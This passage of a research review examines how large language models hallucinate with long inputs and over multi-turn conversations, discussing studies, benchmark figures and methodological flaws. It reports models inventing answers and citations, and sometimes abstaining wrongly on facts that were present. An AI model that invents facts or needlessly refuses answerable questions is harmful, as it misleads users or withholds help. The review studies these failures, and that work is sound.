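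Each length also had its own documents and questions, so the questions may have been harder at some lengths than at others. In the earlier study, Roig tested ten models on four sets of questions about a single collection of documents. A model's fabrication rate typically differed by about three percentage points between its best and worst sets, and by 7.3 points in one case. A slightly harder set of questions at 128,000 tokens could therefore produce much of the median increase of 3.8 points. Using too few questions can also make the rates unreliable. At 32,000 tokens, the earlier study had only about 11 questions on things absent from the documents, and Qwen3 Next appeared to fabricate 40.9% of the time, against 7.04% in the March study.

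The evidence for a rise in fabrication is stronger at 200,000 tokens, where all 11 models fabricated more than at 32,000, by a median of 9.6 points.

The most alarming figure in the study came from GLM 4.6, which answered 69.53% of the questions about absent things at 200,000 tokens, after being among the better models at 32,000 and still reasonable at 128,000. The earlier study found much the same jump with different questions. GLM 4.7, the next version, improved between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, so testing it only up to that length would have given no warning that its rate would rise to 46.73% at 200,000. No other model's rate grew by more than about 15 points over the whole range. The jump is therefore more likely to reflect a weakness in these two related models, or in how the software ran them at that length, than a general problem with models.

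MiniMax M2, DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen3 Next changed by about a point or less between the two shorter lengths, which is within the noise, since two servers with the same hardware gave rates of 24.0% and 21.6% for one model. Most of the clear improvements came from models that did badly at everything. Llama 3.2 1B, for example, answered only 15% of the single-document questions correctly at 32,000 tokens. A weak model that answers "unknown" more often will invent less even if its comprehension of the documents hasn't improved.

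People often set the temperature to zero to reduce fabrication, and Roig's results slightly favour zero for that purpose. Roig tested zero and three higher settings, and one of the higher settings gave the lowest fabrication rate in 48 of 90 combinations of model, length and hardware. Roig uses this count to argue against zero as a general rule, but if temperature made no difference, a higher setting would have come out lowest about 68 times. A better reason to avoid zero is that models got stuck in endless repetition more often at that setting. At 200,000 tokens, GLM 4.7 did this in 2.59% of replies at temperature zero and 0.05% at the highest setting.

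### Finding facts and refusing to invent them

At 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 89.95% of the single-document questions (Roig calls this the grounding score). It also answered 53.04% of the questions about things that were not in the documents (the fabrication rate). GLM 4.5 Air had almost the same grounding score, 91.07%, but a fabrication rate of 5.75%. The two models would have seemed about equally reliable if the test had included only answerable questions.

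The scores can differ this much because a model can do well on ordinary questions without detecting when an answer is missing. A model that always returns the closest match will usually be right when the document contains the fact and always wrong when it doesn't. A model that replies "unknown" to everything never fabricates but gives no useful answers, so neither score is very informative alone.

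Roig suggests that developers train resistance to fabrication separately, since models from the same developer tended to have similar fabrication rates, but the similarity is loose. The best rates of the three Llama 3.1 models at 32,000 tokens were 26.5%, 40.0% and 49.5%, and GLM 4.7's was more than ten times GLM 4.5's. Roig did not examine how the models were trained.

Longer input lowered scores most on questions that combine documents. Between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens, Qwen3 Coder 480B's grounding score fell from 92.86% to 81.71%, while its accuracy on combined questions fell from 93.07% to 60.70%. Factors other than length may also have made these questions harder. In the earlier study, the collection grew from 110 documents at the shortest length to 637 at the longest, so a question about a landlord's leases could require finding and adding up more leases.

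Roig does not count wrong answers to these questions as hallucinations, because a wrong total can come from a missed document or an arithmetic error. That distinction is reasonable for diagnosing a model but matters less to someone reading a summary. If a company holds 15 leases, the statement that it holds 12 is unsupported however the model arrived at it.

All the documents were in English and came from templates. Real files are messier, which could make facts harder to find, but hundreds of near-identical forms may be unusually easy to confuse. The study tested short answers, not summaries, and covered only open models from 2025 or earlier, so its results don't include closed models such as GPT, Claude or Gemini. Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, which supplies AI systems to businesses, and nobody has yet repeated the study with a different test.

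### Telling a model not to make things up

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, tested four closed or commercially served models with a similar method. They condensed Balzac's *La Comédie humaine*, a cycle of novels and stories totalling about two million tokens, to the length they needed and inserted invented facts about the characters. They then gave each model a 30-question quiz. Some questions asked for an inserted fact, some for a conclusion that followed from the facts, and some for information that was not in the text.

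Each model answered the quiz with two different prompts. The standard prompt told the model to give the most logical answer it could infer from the text. The other added an instruction to reply "Not mentioned in the text or story" if the text neither stated nor implied the answer, and ended with "Don't make it up." The next table shows how the scores changed with the added instruction when the text filled each model's entire context. The last column shows the share of questions about absent information that the model handled without inventing anything.

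| Model and input length | Facts found | Correct inferences | No invention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 1,000,000 tokens | 99% → 97% | 98% → 99% | 86% → 86% |
| GPT-5 mini, 272,000 | 89% → 72% | 88% → 68% | 73% → 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 175,000 | 68% → 67% | 48% → 48% | 78% → 77% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, 128,000 | 99% → 97% | 92% → 94% | 84% → 87% |

The instruction had a large effect only on GPT-5 mini, which invented much less but also began to answer that facts were missing when they were in the text. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili call this loss a "safety tax". The loss was much smaller when averaged over all the input lengths they tried. The share of facts found fell by 6 points, from 96.4% to 90.3%, while the share of questions about absent facts that were handled correctly rose by nearly 16 points.

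Whether the instruction is worth using depends on how often people ask about things that are not in the document. Suppose someone asks GPT-5 mini 100 questions about a text that fills its context, and the text doesn't answer ten of them. At the rates in the table, the instruction would prevent about two invented answers and lose about 15 correct ones. If the text didn't answer half of the questions, the two numbers would be about equal. The choice also depends on how much harm each error does, since one false clause in a summary of a contract can do more harm than several replies of "not mentioned".

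The results also cover some of the models missing from Roig's study and show little sign that invention grows with length. With the standard prompt, GPT-5 mini avoided invention on 74.1% of the absent questions on average over all lengths and on 73.0% at full length. For Gemini the figures were 86.5% and 86.0%. Claude Haiku had the largest drop, from 83.2% to 78.0%. For GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku, longer input reduced correct answers more than it increased inventions. GPT-5 mini, one of the models tested, also judged the replies, and a human who checked 60 of them agreed with it on 59.

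The position of the facts affected the same two models. Claude Haiku's share of correct inferences fell to nearly 50% when the facts were in the middle of the text, and GPT-5 mini found about 80% of the facts placed exactly halfway. Gemini and DeepSeek did almost equally well wherever the facts were.

In a further test, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili scattered ten facts across a full-length text in nine patterns. With the standard prompt, GPT-5 mini found all ten when they were spread evenly or concentrated at the two ends, but none in one of the two patterns that clustered them near the middle. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili conclude that dispersed evidence causes a "distributional collapse". GPT-5 mini's scores suggest the opposite, since it did best when the facts were widely spread. Claude Haiku's scores fit this conclusion better. At full length, it found 68% of the facts when they were in a single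 paragraph and 30% when they were spread evenly.

These scores come from one quiz per pattern and prompt, with ten questions of each kind. The model answered the whole quiz in a single reply, so one reply that said "not mentioned" throughout would score zero for finding facts. The paper's significance test treats the ten answers as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. In the quiz where GPT-5 mini found none of the facts, it also scored 100% for avoiding invention, as would a model that refused every question.

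### Adding text that has nothing to do with the question

A longer collection of leases has more details to mix up and more items to count. To isolate the effect of length, researchers therefore keep the question and the evidence the same and add irrelevant text around them.

In *Context Rot* (July 2025), Hong, Troynikov and Huber tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They hid one sentence in a long text of essays or scientific papers and asked a question that only this sentence answered. All the models did worse as the surrounding text grew. They got worse faster when the question and the hidden sentence were less alike in meaning, although the better models could answer the same questions when the text was short.

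The researchers then added near-misses. One question asked for the best writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate. The answer was to write every week, and the near-misses included advice from a professor and from a high school classmate. A single near-miss lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the loss grew with input length. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 tended to reply that they could find no answer, while the GPT models often confidently gave a near-miss as the answer. So the same loss of accuracy can mean more abstentions in one model and more hallucinations in another.

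The same difference appeared when Hong and colleagues asked models 306 questions about long chat histories. They gave each model either the full history, about 113,000 tokens on average, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. All the models did better with the short version, and the Claude models had the largest gap, mostly because they abstained. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly answered that the history did not give the dates of two events.

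Models found the hidden sentence more easily when the researchers shuffled the surrounding sentences into random order. This is difficult to explain, because if irrelevant text did harm only by taking up space, its order would make no difference. The researchers work for Chroma, whose database software selects relevant passages for models to read, so the company benefits if people believe that long inputs are unreliable. However, they published their code, and other tests have also found that models do worse with more filler.

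Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested whether longer input makes models less accurate even when they can find all the information they need. They took standard problems in mathematics, coding and general knowledge and put up to about 30,000 tokens of filler between the information and the question. To check that the model could still find the information, they had it copy the problem word for word. Llama 3.1 8B copied 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly at the longest setting, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%.

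They then replaced the filler with blank spaces, which reduced the loss of accuracy but did not eliminate it. Next, they blocked two small open models from attending to the filler, so that each model worked from the same words as in the short version, only further apart. Accuracy still fell by between 8 and 50 points at 30,000 tokens, depending on the model and the task. It also fell by up to 20 points when the researchers put the blank spaces before both the information and the question, keeping the two together, so distance alone does not explain the drop.

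Blank spaces hurt larger models less. At 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points in mathematics and 1 in general knowledge, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points in mathematics. The results for Claude are harder to trust. Its general-knowledge score fell from 82.2% to 14.6%, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it had probably stopped giving valid answers. Its published figures for two other tasks are identical at every length, which suggests a copying error.

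These experiments measured wrong answers, not all of which are hallucinations. In one example from Du and colleagues, a model correctly repeated that x1 = 100 and x2 = x1, derived x2 = 100, and then answered that it did not have the value of x2. The model failed to use a fact it had already stated, and abstained when it could have answered.

### Shorter reasoning

Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, offer a partial explanation for the lost accuracy in reasoning models. They put passages of Shakespeare in front of olympiad mathematics problems, and all five models they tested reasoned less and solved fewer problems. Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning shrank from about 28,800 tokens to 16,400, and its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.8%. Gemini 3 Flash lost only 2.5 points, and its accuracy on a set of science questions did not change.

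The models dismissed the plays in a line or so and were not confused by them. Most of the lost reasoning would have come after the model reached a possible answer, when it would normally have checked it. To test this, the researchers took nearly finished pieces of reasoning, cut off the last 64 tokens and had Qwen3-32B write them again. The model ended its reasoning within those tokens 21% of the time with no added text before the problem, and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare before it. Adding the Shakespeare also made words that often introduce a second look, such as "wait" and "but", about half as common.

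This comparison is persuasive because the reasoning up to the cut was the same in both cases. A model that checks its work less could also include more unsupported claims in a summary, but the experiment tested only problems with a definite answer.

### Frontier models in 2026

The strongest recent models are much less sensitive to irrelevant text. In *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, Arjmandi (August 2026) reversed the padding experiment by cutting long prompts to a quarter of their length. One version removed only irrelevant text, and the other removed the middle of the prompt, whatever it contained. The table shows the share of correct answers on BABILong, a test that uses the text of old books to hide simple statements about where people and objects are.

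| Model | Full prompt | Irrelevant text removed | Middle removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 28% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 43% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73% | 73% | 28% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 95% | 31% |

The two weaker models improved when filler was removed, while Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 hardly changed. The full prompts were no longer than 32,000 tokens, and a quarter of them had no filler, which makes any effect look smaller. On a second test, with prompts of up to 200,000 tokens about the links in a network, removing irrelevant links made no significant difference to any of the four models. In the last column, cutting out the middle of the prompt usually removed the answer too, so a researcher who shortened prompts that way would wrongly conclude that models need long ones.

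Other studies also suggest that length by itself has a limited effect. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) tested models on many items at once and padded each item with meaningless sentences. The padding more than doubled the length of the prompts, but success rates stayed much the same when the number of items did not change. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) reports that padding prompts to between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens did not harm every model, though some did much worse when the padding was English text. In *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), one measure of how much irrelevant text disturbed the answers kept rising for GPT-5.4 up to 10,000 tokens of padding, but levelled off after 100 tokens for GPT-5.5.

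Difficulty seems to matter more than length for these models. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tests GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on inputs of 128,000 to 365,000 tokens. Several of the models did quite well on the easier tasks, but all did far worse as the tasks became harder. None of these experiments counted invented answers, so they don't show whether frontier models fabricate more when the input is longer. Roig's questions about absent things would test this directly.

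### Giving the model less to read

To remove irrelevant text, Du and colleagues had models first copy out the relevant information and then solve the problem from the copy alone. With about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised Mistral 7B's accuracy in mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained at most 4 points on questions about sets of documents. The method depends on the model copying the right passages, because it cannot use anything it leaves out.

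Many commercial systems similarly use a search program to pick out passages for the model to read. *When Context Overwhelms* (April 2026), a comparison using the reasoning model K2-Think-v2, gives this approach only weak support. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that draw on more than one article, the hallucination rate was 10.3% with selected passages and 12.3% with the full documents. On conversations about several documents, the rate ranged from about 20% to 33% and did not rise steadily as the share of irrelevant documents grew. The scoring is also doubtful. On questions about stories, the average overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones was below 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, apparently because the model wrote long explanations when the scoring was designed for answers of a few words.

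For recent models, the clearest benefit of limiting context comes from coding. In *You don't need long context* (November 2026), software agents worked under a cap on context size and condensed earlier material whenever they came close to it. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.5 gained 4.8 points in accuracy and GPT-5.6 Sol gained 4.4. In one set of tasks, Opus 4.5 gained most with a cap of 32,000 tokens. A coding agent can run its program to see whether it lost an important detail when it condensed its notes, whereas someone reading a summary of a condensed report would have to check the original.

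## Simulated conversations in which a task is spread over several turns

In a conversation, the model's earlier replies stay in its context, including any guesses it made before the user had explained everything. To measure how much this harms performance, researchers give a model the same task in a single message and again in pieces over several turns, where a turn is one user message and the model's reply.

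### One problem in five messages

In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) split existing test questions into short pieces they call shards. The work first appeared in 2025 and won a best paper award at ICLR in 2026, according to Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation* page.

One of the questions is a school maths problem that asks how long Jay will take to have 60 snowballs ready for a fight with his sister if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the conversation version, the user's first message asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready. The next four messages add the snowball fight, his hourly rate, his target and the melting, one at a time. The right answer is five hours, because eight snowballs melt each hour, leaving a net gain of 12. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will probably give three hours.

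GPT-4o mini plays the user. It has the full list of pieces of the task and reveals at most one per turn, choosing whichever best fits the conversation. The model under test isn't told that more details are coming. It can respond with a question or an answer at any point, and the conversation ends when an answer is correct or the pieces run out. Only the best answer counts, so the model gets several chances in a conversation but only one when the whole task comes in a single message. A manual check found that mistakes by the simulated user or the scoring software disadvantaged the model in fewer than 2% of conversations.

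The researchers ran more than 200,000 simulations with 15 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The six tasks were to write Python functions, database queries, commands to other software, answers to maths problems, table captions and summaries.

As a control, they also gave the models all the pieces in one message, as a bulleted list. The models then scored 95.1% of what they had scored with the original wording, so the rewording explains little of what happened in the conversations. This result may not hold for rewording in general, because the researchers had already discarded questions on which models given the list scored less than 80% of what they scored with the original wording in trial runs.

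### Lower scores and less consistent ones

Scores averaged 39% lower in conversations than when models received the complete instruction, and every model did worse on every task. GPT-4o's score, for example, fell from 93.8% to 67.9% in maths and from 93.6% to 42.3% on database queries. Scores for the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, fell about as much as the others'.

Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times and scored each run from 0 to 100. From these ten scores, S, they calculated two measures:

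aptitude = 90th percentile of S

unreliability = 90th percentile of S − 10th percentile of S

Aptitude is how well a model scores in its good runs, and unreliability is the gap between its good and bad runs. On average, aptitude fell by 16%, from about 76 points to 65, and unreliability rose by 112%, from about 24 points to 50. These percentages have different baselines, so they don't add up to the 39% fall. The 10th-percentile score dropped from about 53 to 15, so performance fell much more in bad runs than in good ones.

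The researchers conclude that models in conversation lose more reliability than aptitude. This contrast comes partly from the formulas. In four of the six tasks, an answer scores either 0 or 100. On these tasks, a model that solves a problem in two to eight of its ten runs scores 100 for both aptitude and unreliability on that problem. If its success rate falls from 100% to 60%, its measured aptitude therefore stays the same. The result does show that the models could still solve most of the problems, so a second attempt has a fair chance of succeeding.

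Setting the temperature to zero to reduce randomness did not make GPT-4o consistent in conversation, where a small difference in an early reply can change everything that follows. Its unreliability was 29.7, even with the simulated user's temperature also at zero, compared with 2.8 when it received the whole instruction at once.

In a further test, the researchers divided 31 complex instructions into one to eight pieces. GPT-4o's unreliability rose from 19 with one piece to 49 with two and 71 with eight, so two turns were enough for the problem to appear. Scores did not fall when models translated a German document two sentences at a time. Each pair of sentences can be translated almost independently, whereas learning that snowballs melt changes the whole answer to the snowball question.

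### Summarising twenty documents, two at a time

For the summary task, each model received 20 documents, two per turn, and wrote an updated summary each time. The summaries were bulleted lists of up to 300 words that cited the documents. An LLM judge scored how many of the expected findings a summary contained and how well it cited them. The material totalled less than 20,000 tokens, so this was not a test of very long input.

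| Model | All documents at once | Two per turn | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.2 | 24.9 | 20% |
| o3 | 30.7 | 26.5 | 14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 29.3 | 23.6 | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.1 | 26.1 | 10% |
| GPT-4.1 | 26.5 | 13.3 | 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.1 | 17.2 | 34% |
| Command A | 24.3 | 4.9 | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 23.9 | 10.6 | 56% |

The models differed far more here than in their overall averages. Some of the fall may come from the scoring. In conversation, models often exceeded the 300-word limit, and the researchers then cut words from every bullet point until the summary fitted. This could have removed correct findings or citations.

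The score also mainly measures whether a summary includes what it should, so the citations are more informative about hallucination. In the first turn, 4% of them pointed to documents the user had not supplied. By the eighth turn, the figure was about 5%, inferred from the published shares. Invented citations therefore hardly became more common as the conversation went on, even though the summaries got worse.

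The models did change which documents they used. In summaries from the eighth turn, 20% of citations went to the two newest documents, 13% to the two from the first turn, and only 8% each to those from the second and third turns. The researchers had assigned documents to turns at random, so the middle ones were no less relevant. They compare this pattern to the "lost in the middle" effect in long documents. An even split would have given each turn about 12%, though, so the first turn's documents received roughly an even share and the clearest bias was towards the newest. Similarly, Wan and colleagues found that summaries of large document sets were most faithful when the important documents came last.

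### Invented details and early answers

These experiments count failed tasks, and a task can fail without any hallucination. In one conversation, the user asks Llama 3.1 8B for the total calories in Andrew's pastries. The model invents four pastries, including a chocolate croissant and a hazelnut tiramisu strip, and counts their calories. When the user mentions 200 mini cinnamon rolls and 300 mini muffins, the model adds them to its invented list. It eventually calculates, correctly, that the rolls contain 40,000 calories and the muffins 45,000, but it gives 45,000 as its final answer instead of adding the two to get 85,000. The invented pastries may have contributed to this omission, but the omission itself isn't a hallucination.

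Laban and colleagues looked for signs that early assumptions cause failures in general. In maths and coding, the average score was 30.9 when a model first proposed an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. They suggest that a premature answer contains guesses that later conflict with what the user says. The comparison is observational, and it may exaggerate the benefit of waiting because a conversation ends as soon as an answer is correct. If the researchers measured progress against the turns that actually took place, every correct first answer would count as late.

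Answers also grew as conversations went on. Final answers were 20% to 300% longer than answers to the complete instruction, depending on the task. Even correct Python programs were 27% longer, apparently because the models kept code left over from earlier attempts.

When the same model attempted the same problem several times, longer replies tended to come with lower scores on five of the six tasks. In the summary task, the fifth of conversations with the shortest replies scored 15.4 on average, and the fifth with the longest scored 10.3. The exception was the task of writing commands to other software, where the shortest replies scored worst. In the tasks with right or wrong answers, success could explain the shorter replies, because a correct answer ends the conversation before replies get longer.

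### Restating everything

Repeating the user's information should help if the only problem were that it is scattered. Laban and colleagues tried two ways of repeating it on the four tasks with right or wrong answers. In one, a final message told the model that its earlier answers were wrong and listed every detail again. In the other, each message repeated all the details so far and added a new one.

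| Condition | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Complete instruction in one message | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| All pieces in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece per turn | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One piece per turn, everything restated at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |
| Everything so far restated at each turn | 65.3 | 61.8 |

Restating everything at the end recovered about half of the loss for both models. Restating at each turn recovered 18% of it for GPT-4o and 31% for GPT-4o mini. Telling the model that the user might leave things out and that it could ask for clarification raised GPT-4o's score by only one point.

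The final restatement also shows that the earlier turns hurt GPT-4o's performance. It contained the same details as the bulleted list, on which GPT-4o scored 90.9, and any correct answer from an earlier turn also counted. GPT-4o should have scored at least 90.9 if the earlier turns were harmless, but it scored 76.6. The researchers therefore advise users to ask the model to collect everything they have told it, and then to paste the result into a new conversation.

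### Changing what the model said earlier

The harm could come from the model's own replies or from the way the user's messages are split up. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) tested the first possibility by deleting the model's replies from maths conversations, which recovered part of the lost accuracy. Some of the original conversations had failed because the model invented a detail in an early turn and carried it through later replies into a wrong answer.

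*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a much weaker effect on average. The researchers gave the six tasks to GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B, and scored only the last answer in each conversation. They then took nearly 3,000 finished conversations, replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write the last one again. The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1. Spreading the tasks over several turns had lowered scores by about 0.186, so replacing the earlier replies recovered only about a seventh of the loss.

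The average includes both large gains and large losses. Scores rose by 0.223 on commands to other software but fell by 0.133 in coding, perhaps because an earlier draft of a program is useful to build on. DeepSeek V3.2's score fell by 0.149 across all tasks. Among tasks with right or wrong answers, the edit turned 51% of failures into successes and 15% of successes into failures. Repeating "Acknowledged" to match the length of the original replies did not change the results, so the content of the replies mattered rather than their length.

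These results suggest that models relying on their own earlier mistakes probably doesn't explain most of the loss. After the edit, the conversation contained everything the user had said and none of the model's errors, yet the model still scored far below its single-message result. However, a series of identical one-word replies is unusual in a conversation and may encourage the model to give another short reply.

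Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of them, at least one replacement improved the final score. This figure overstates the influence of individual replies, because some failed conversations would succeed on a second attempt without any edit. For 40 conversations by Qwen3-14B, they compared each edit with a rerun that changed nothing. Of 219 edits, 57 improved the result, 127 made no difference and 35 made it worse. A reply's position in the conversation hardly mattered, so there is no simple rule for which ones to delete.

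Evidence for self-conditioning, where a model's earlier errors lead to more, is stronger in mechanical tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) tested it by giving models a list of words with a number for each. At every turn, the models had to look up more words and add their numbers to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors it contained, the more the models went on to make. The effect persisted in larger models but largely disappeared in models that reasoned before answering. This agrees with the DNA experiment by Amit and colleagues.

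A long series of similar steps gives the model many examples of its own errors to imitate. The conversations in Laban and colleagues' work are short and mostly build towards one answer, so a single false assumption may matter more in them than a pattern of mistakes. That would explain why removing the model's replies fully fixes some conversations but doesn't help many others.

### Newer models and users who change their minds

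The models in the original experiment are now old. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated it on newer models in 2026 and that the fall in accuracy shrank from 39% to 33%. Some of the newer models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. According to the article, however, the 33% is measured against results with all the pieces in one message, and the 39% against results with the original wording. Measured the new way, the old fall was about 36%, so the real improvement may be only about three percentage points.

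Other recent results suggest more progress. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points in conversation, compared with 19.3 for GPT-4o. The summary task was the most stable of the six tasks.

In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) distinguished between a simulated user adding a detail later, correcting one (a restaurant in Brooklyn instead of New York) and moving on to a related task (booking a table at the restaurant). Each conversation ended with a request from an existing test, so the researchers could check the last answer automatically. The table shows GPT 5.5's accuracy.

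| Condition | Maths | Database queries | Web research | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single message | 99.0% | 80.0% | 65.0% | 86.0% |
| Two details added later | 96.0% | 76.0% | 46.0% | 80.0% |
| Two details corrected | 97.0% | 77.0% | 61.0% | 90.0% |
| Two changes of task | 87.5% | 65.0% | 62.0% | 82.0% |
| All of these | 80.5% | 71.0% | 57.0% | 80.0% |

GPT 5.5 scored only three points lower in maths when details were added later, whereas GPT-4o had scored 26 points lower in the earlier experiment. The two sets of conversations differ, and the newer ones revealed fewer details separately, but the gap is large. In web research, GPT 5.5 scored 19 points lower when details were added later. Corrections did little harm. There were only 50 coding problems and 100 each for databases and research, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

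Changes of task were harder for the model in maths and database queries. After a change, it has to keep the details that still apply and drop the rest. When Tack and colleagues asked GPT 5.1 at each turn what the user currently wanted, it was right 98% of the time after two added details, 96% after two corrections and 82% after two changes of task. Many of the wrong answers therefore probably came from misunderstanding the request.

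These models also did better when the user repeated the complete current request at every turn. In conversations with two changes of task, this repetition raised GPT 5.5's accuracy on database queries from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% the model reached with a single message.

Some of the largest falls in this study have a more mundane cause. GPT 5.1 fell from 72% to zero in coding because it used up its 100 tool calls per turn, mostly looking through files. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same limit and fell only from 86% to 84%.

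### When the model also searches for documents

If an assistant searches for documents before it replies, splitting a question over several turns also makes its searches worse. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, measured this in 1.5 million simulated conversations based on 750 questions that require facts from more than one document. They tested ten language models with seven search methods and without search. Compared with answers to the full question, answers in conversation scored 11.7% lower when the search used all of the user's messages so far and 16.3% lower when it used only the latest message.

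In this study, rewording mattered more than the number of turns. One question asks who married a man who starred in *Marcus Welby, M.D.* In the conversational version, the user first asks who married someone, then says that the husband starred in something, and then names the programme. Even in a single message, these vague sentences make a poor search query. The next table shows how much of the loss, in points out of 100, came from rewording the question and how much came from spreading it over several turns. Negative numbers are gains.

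| Search method | Loss from rewording | Loss from spreading over turns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (matches words) | 11.7 | −5.2 | 6.5 |
| HippoRAG2 | 7.1 | −0.3 | 6.8 |
| HippoRAG | 1.4 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| LightRAG | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| No search | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |

Averaged over all seven search methods, rewording lowered scores by 5.8 points, and spreading the same pieces over several turns raised them by 0.6. The gain is partly an effect of the design, because a conversation allows several searches and answers, and the best answer counts. Models also had trouble combining what they found. Even when the search found every relevant document both for the full question and during the conversation, answers in conversation scored 11.6 points lower than answers to the full question.

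How much restating helped depended on the search method. HippoRAG, LightRAG and ToG-2 first use a language model to pick out names or keywords from the question, so awkward phrasing affects them less. With these methods, a final message that restated everything recovered between 92% and 123% of the loss. With the other four, it recovered only 7% to 39%, since the restated question still contained the vague sentences. For those four, rewriting the question from scratch would work better than repeating the old messages.

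## Counts of unsupported claims from turn to turn

The experiments on simulated conversations mostly counted failed tasks rather than hallucinations. Researchers have to check the claims in each reply to find out whether hallucinations become more common as a conversation goes on. Follow-up questions are also often harder than opening ones, so researchers have to rule out difficulty as the cause of any rise.

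### Three questions in a row, with sources

HalluHard, which Fan and colleagues released in February 2026, has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. Half of the research-paper questions come from articles with no more than 30 citations. One of the coding questions asks for five Scala libraries that do a particular job. A second language model plays the user and writes a follow-up question after each of the first two replies, so each conversation has three turns. Every question ends with an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim.

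To limit the cost, the researchers checked 100 conversations in each of the first three subjects and sampled five claims from each reply, for a maximum of 1,500 claims per model and subject. Coding replies rarely cite anything, so for these they counted the share with at least one invented package, installation command or function.

The judge extracts cited claims and searches the web up to five times for each. It opens the most promising pages and PDFs and passes the relevant passages to GPT-5 mini, which decides whether the cited work exists as described and whether it supports the claim. If either answer is no, the claim counts as a hallucination. In one example, a model cited the real paper behind SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, and said the questions covered time-sensitive knowledge, but the paper requires answers that don't change over time. A checker that reads only search snippets,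 as SAFE does, could easily miss this error.

Two postgraduates checked more than 120 claims from ten research replies, which took about ten hours. The judge agreed with them on 97.0% of the references and on 87.9% of the decisions about whether the source supported the claim. The postgraduates agreed with each other on 92.5% of those decisions. Most disagreements were about strictness. The judge once rejected a reference because the model gave the article's last page as 644 instead of 645.

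The table shows hallucination rates averaged over the three turns, in per cent.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | GPT-5.2 thinking | GPT-5.2 thinking with web search | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 | 46.0 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.1 |
| Medicine | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.9 |
| Coding | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 | 31.7 |
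| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 | 61.9 |

These rates are high by design. The researchers chose subjects full of obscure details, and a model without web search has to recall each fact along with who published it, when and where. A claim with several parts fails if the source doesn't support all of them, and claims without a citation are left out of the count. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often Claude Opus 4.5 misleads people in ordinary use. The average also combines three rates per claim with one rate per reply, so it is useful only for ranking models.

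### Why the rate rises in law and falls in coding

Over the three turns, hallucination rates rose in law, research and medicine and fell in coding. Fan and colleagues attribute the rise to models conditioning on their own earlier errors, citing as evidence that some false references from the first turn reappeared later. In the research conversations, GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated 34 of its 166 false references from the first turn (20%), while Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256 and DeepSeek's reasoning model 16 of 433, about 4% each.

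Repetition on this scale can explain very little of the rise. The researchers checked at most 500 research claims per turn. If each of GPT-5.2's 34 repeated references accounted for one claim in each of the two later turns, they would make up 6.8% of each turn's claims. But GPT-5.2 got 79% of its research claims wrong, so most of these would probably have been wrong without the repetition. Repetition would therefore add about 1.4 percentage points (6.8% × 21%) to GPT-5.2's error rate and about 0.3 points to Claude Opus 4.5's. These estimates are rough because one reference can support several claims.

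This count would miss cases where a model builds on a false claim without citing the same source again, which models can also do. But nobody counted how often correct references recurred. If they recurred just as often, the repetition would show only that models tend to reuse sources.

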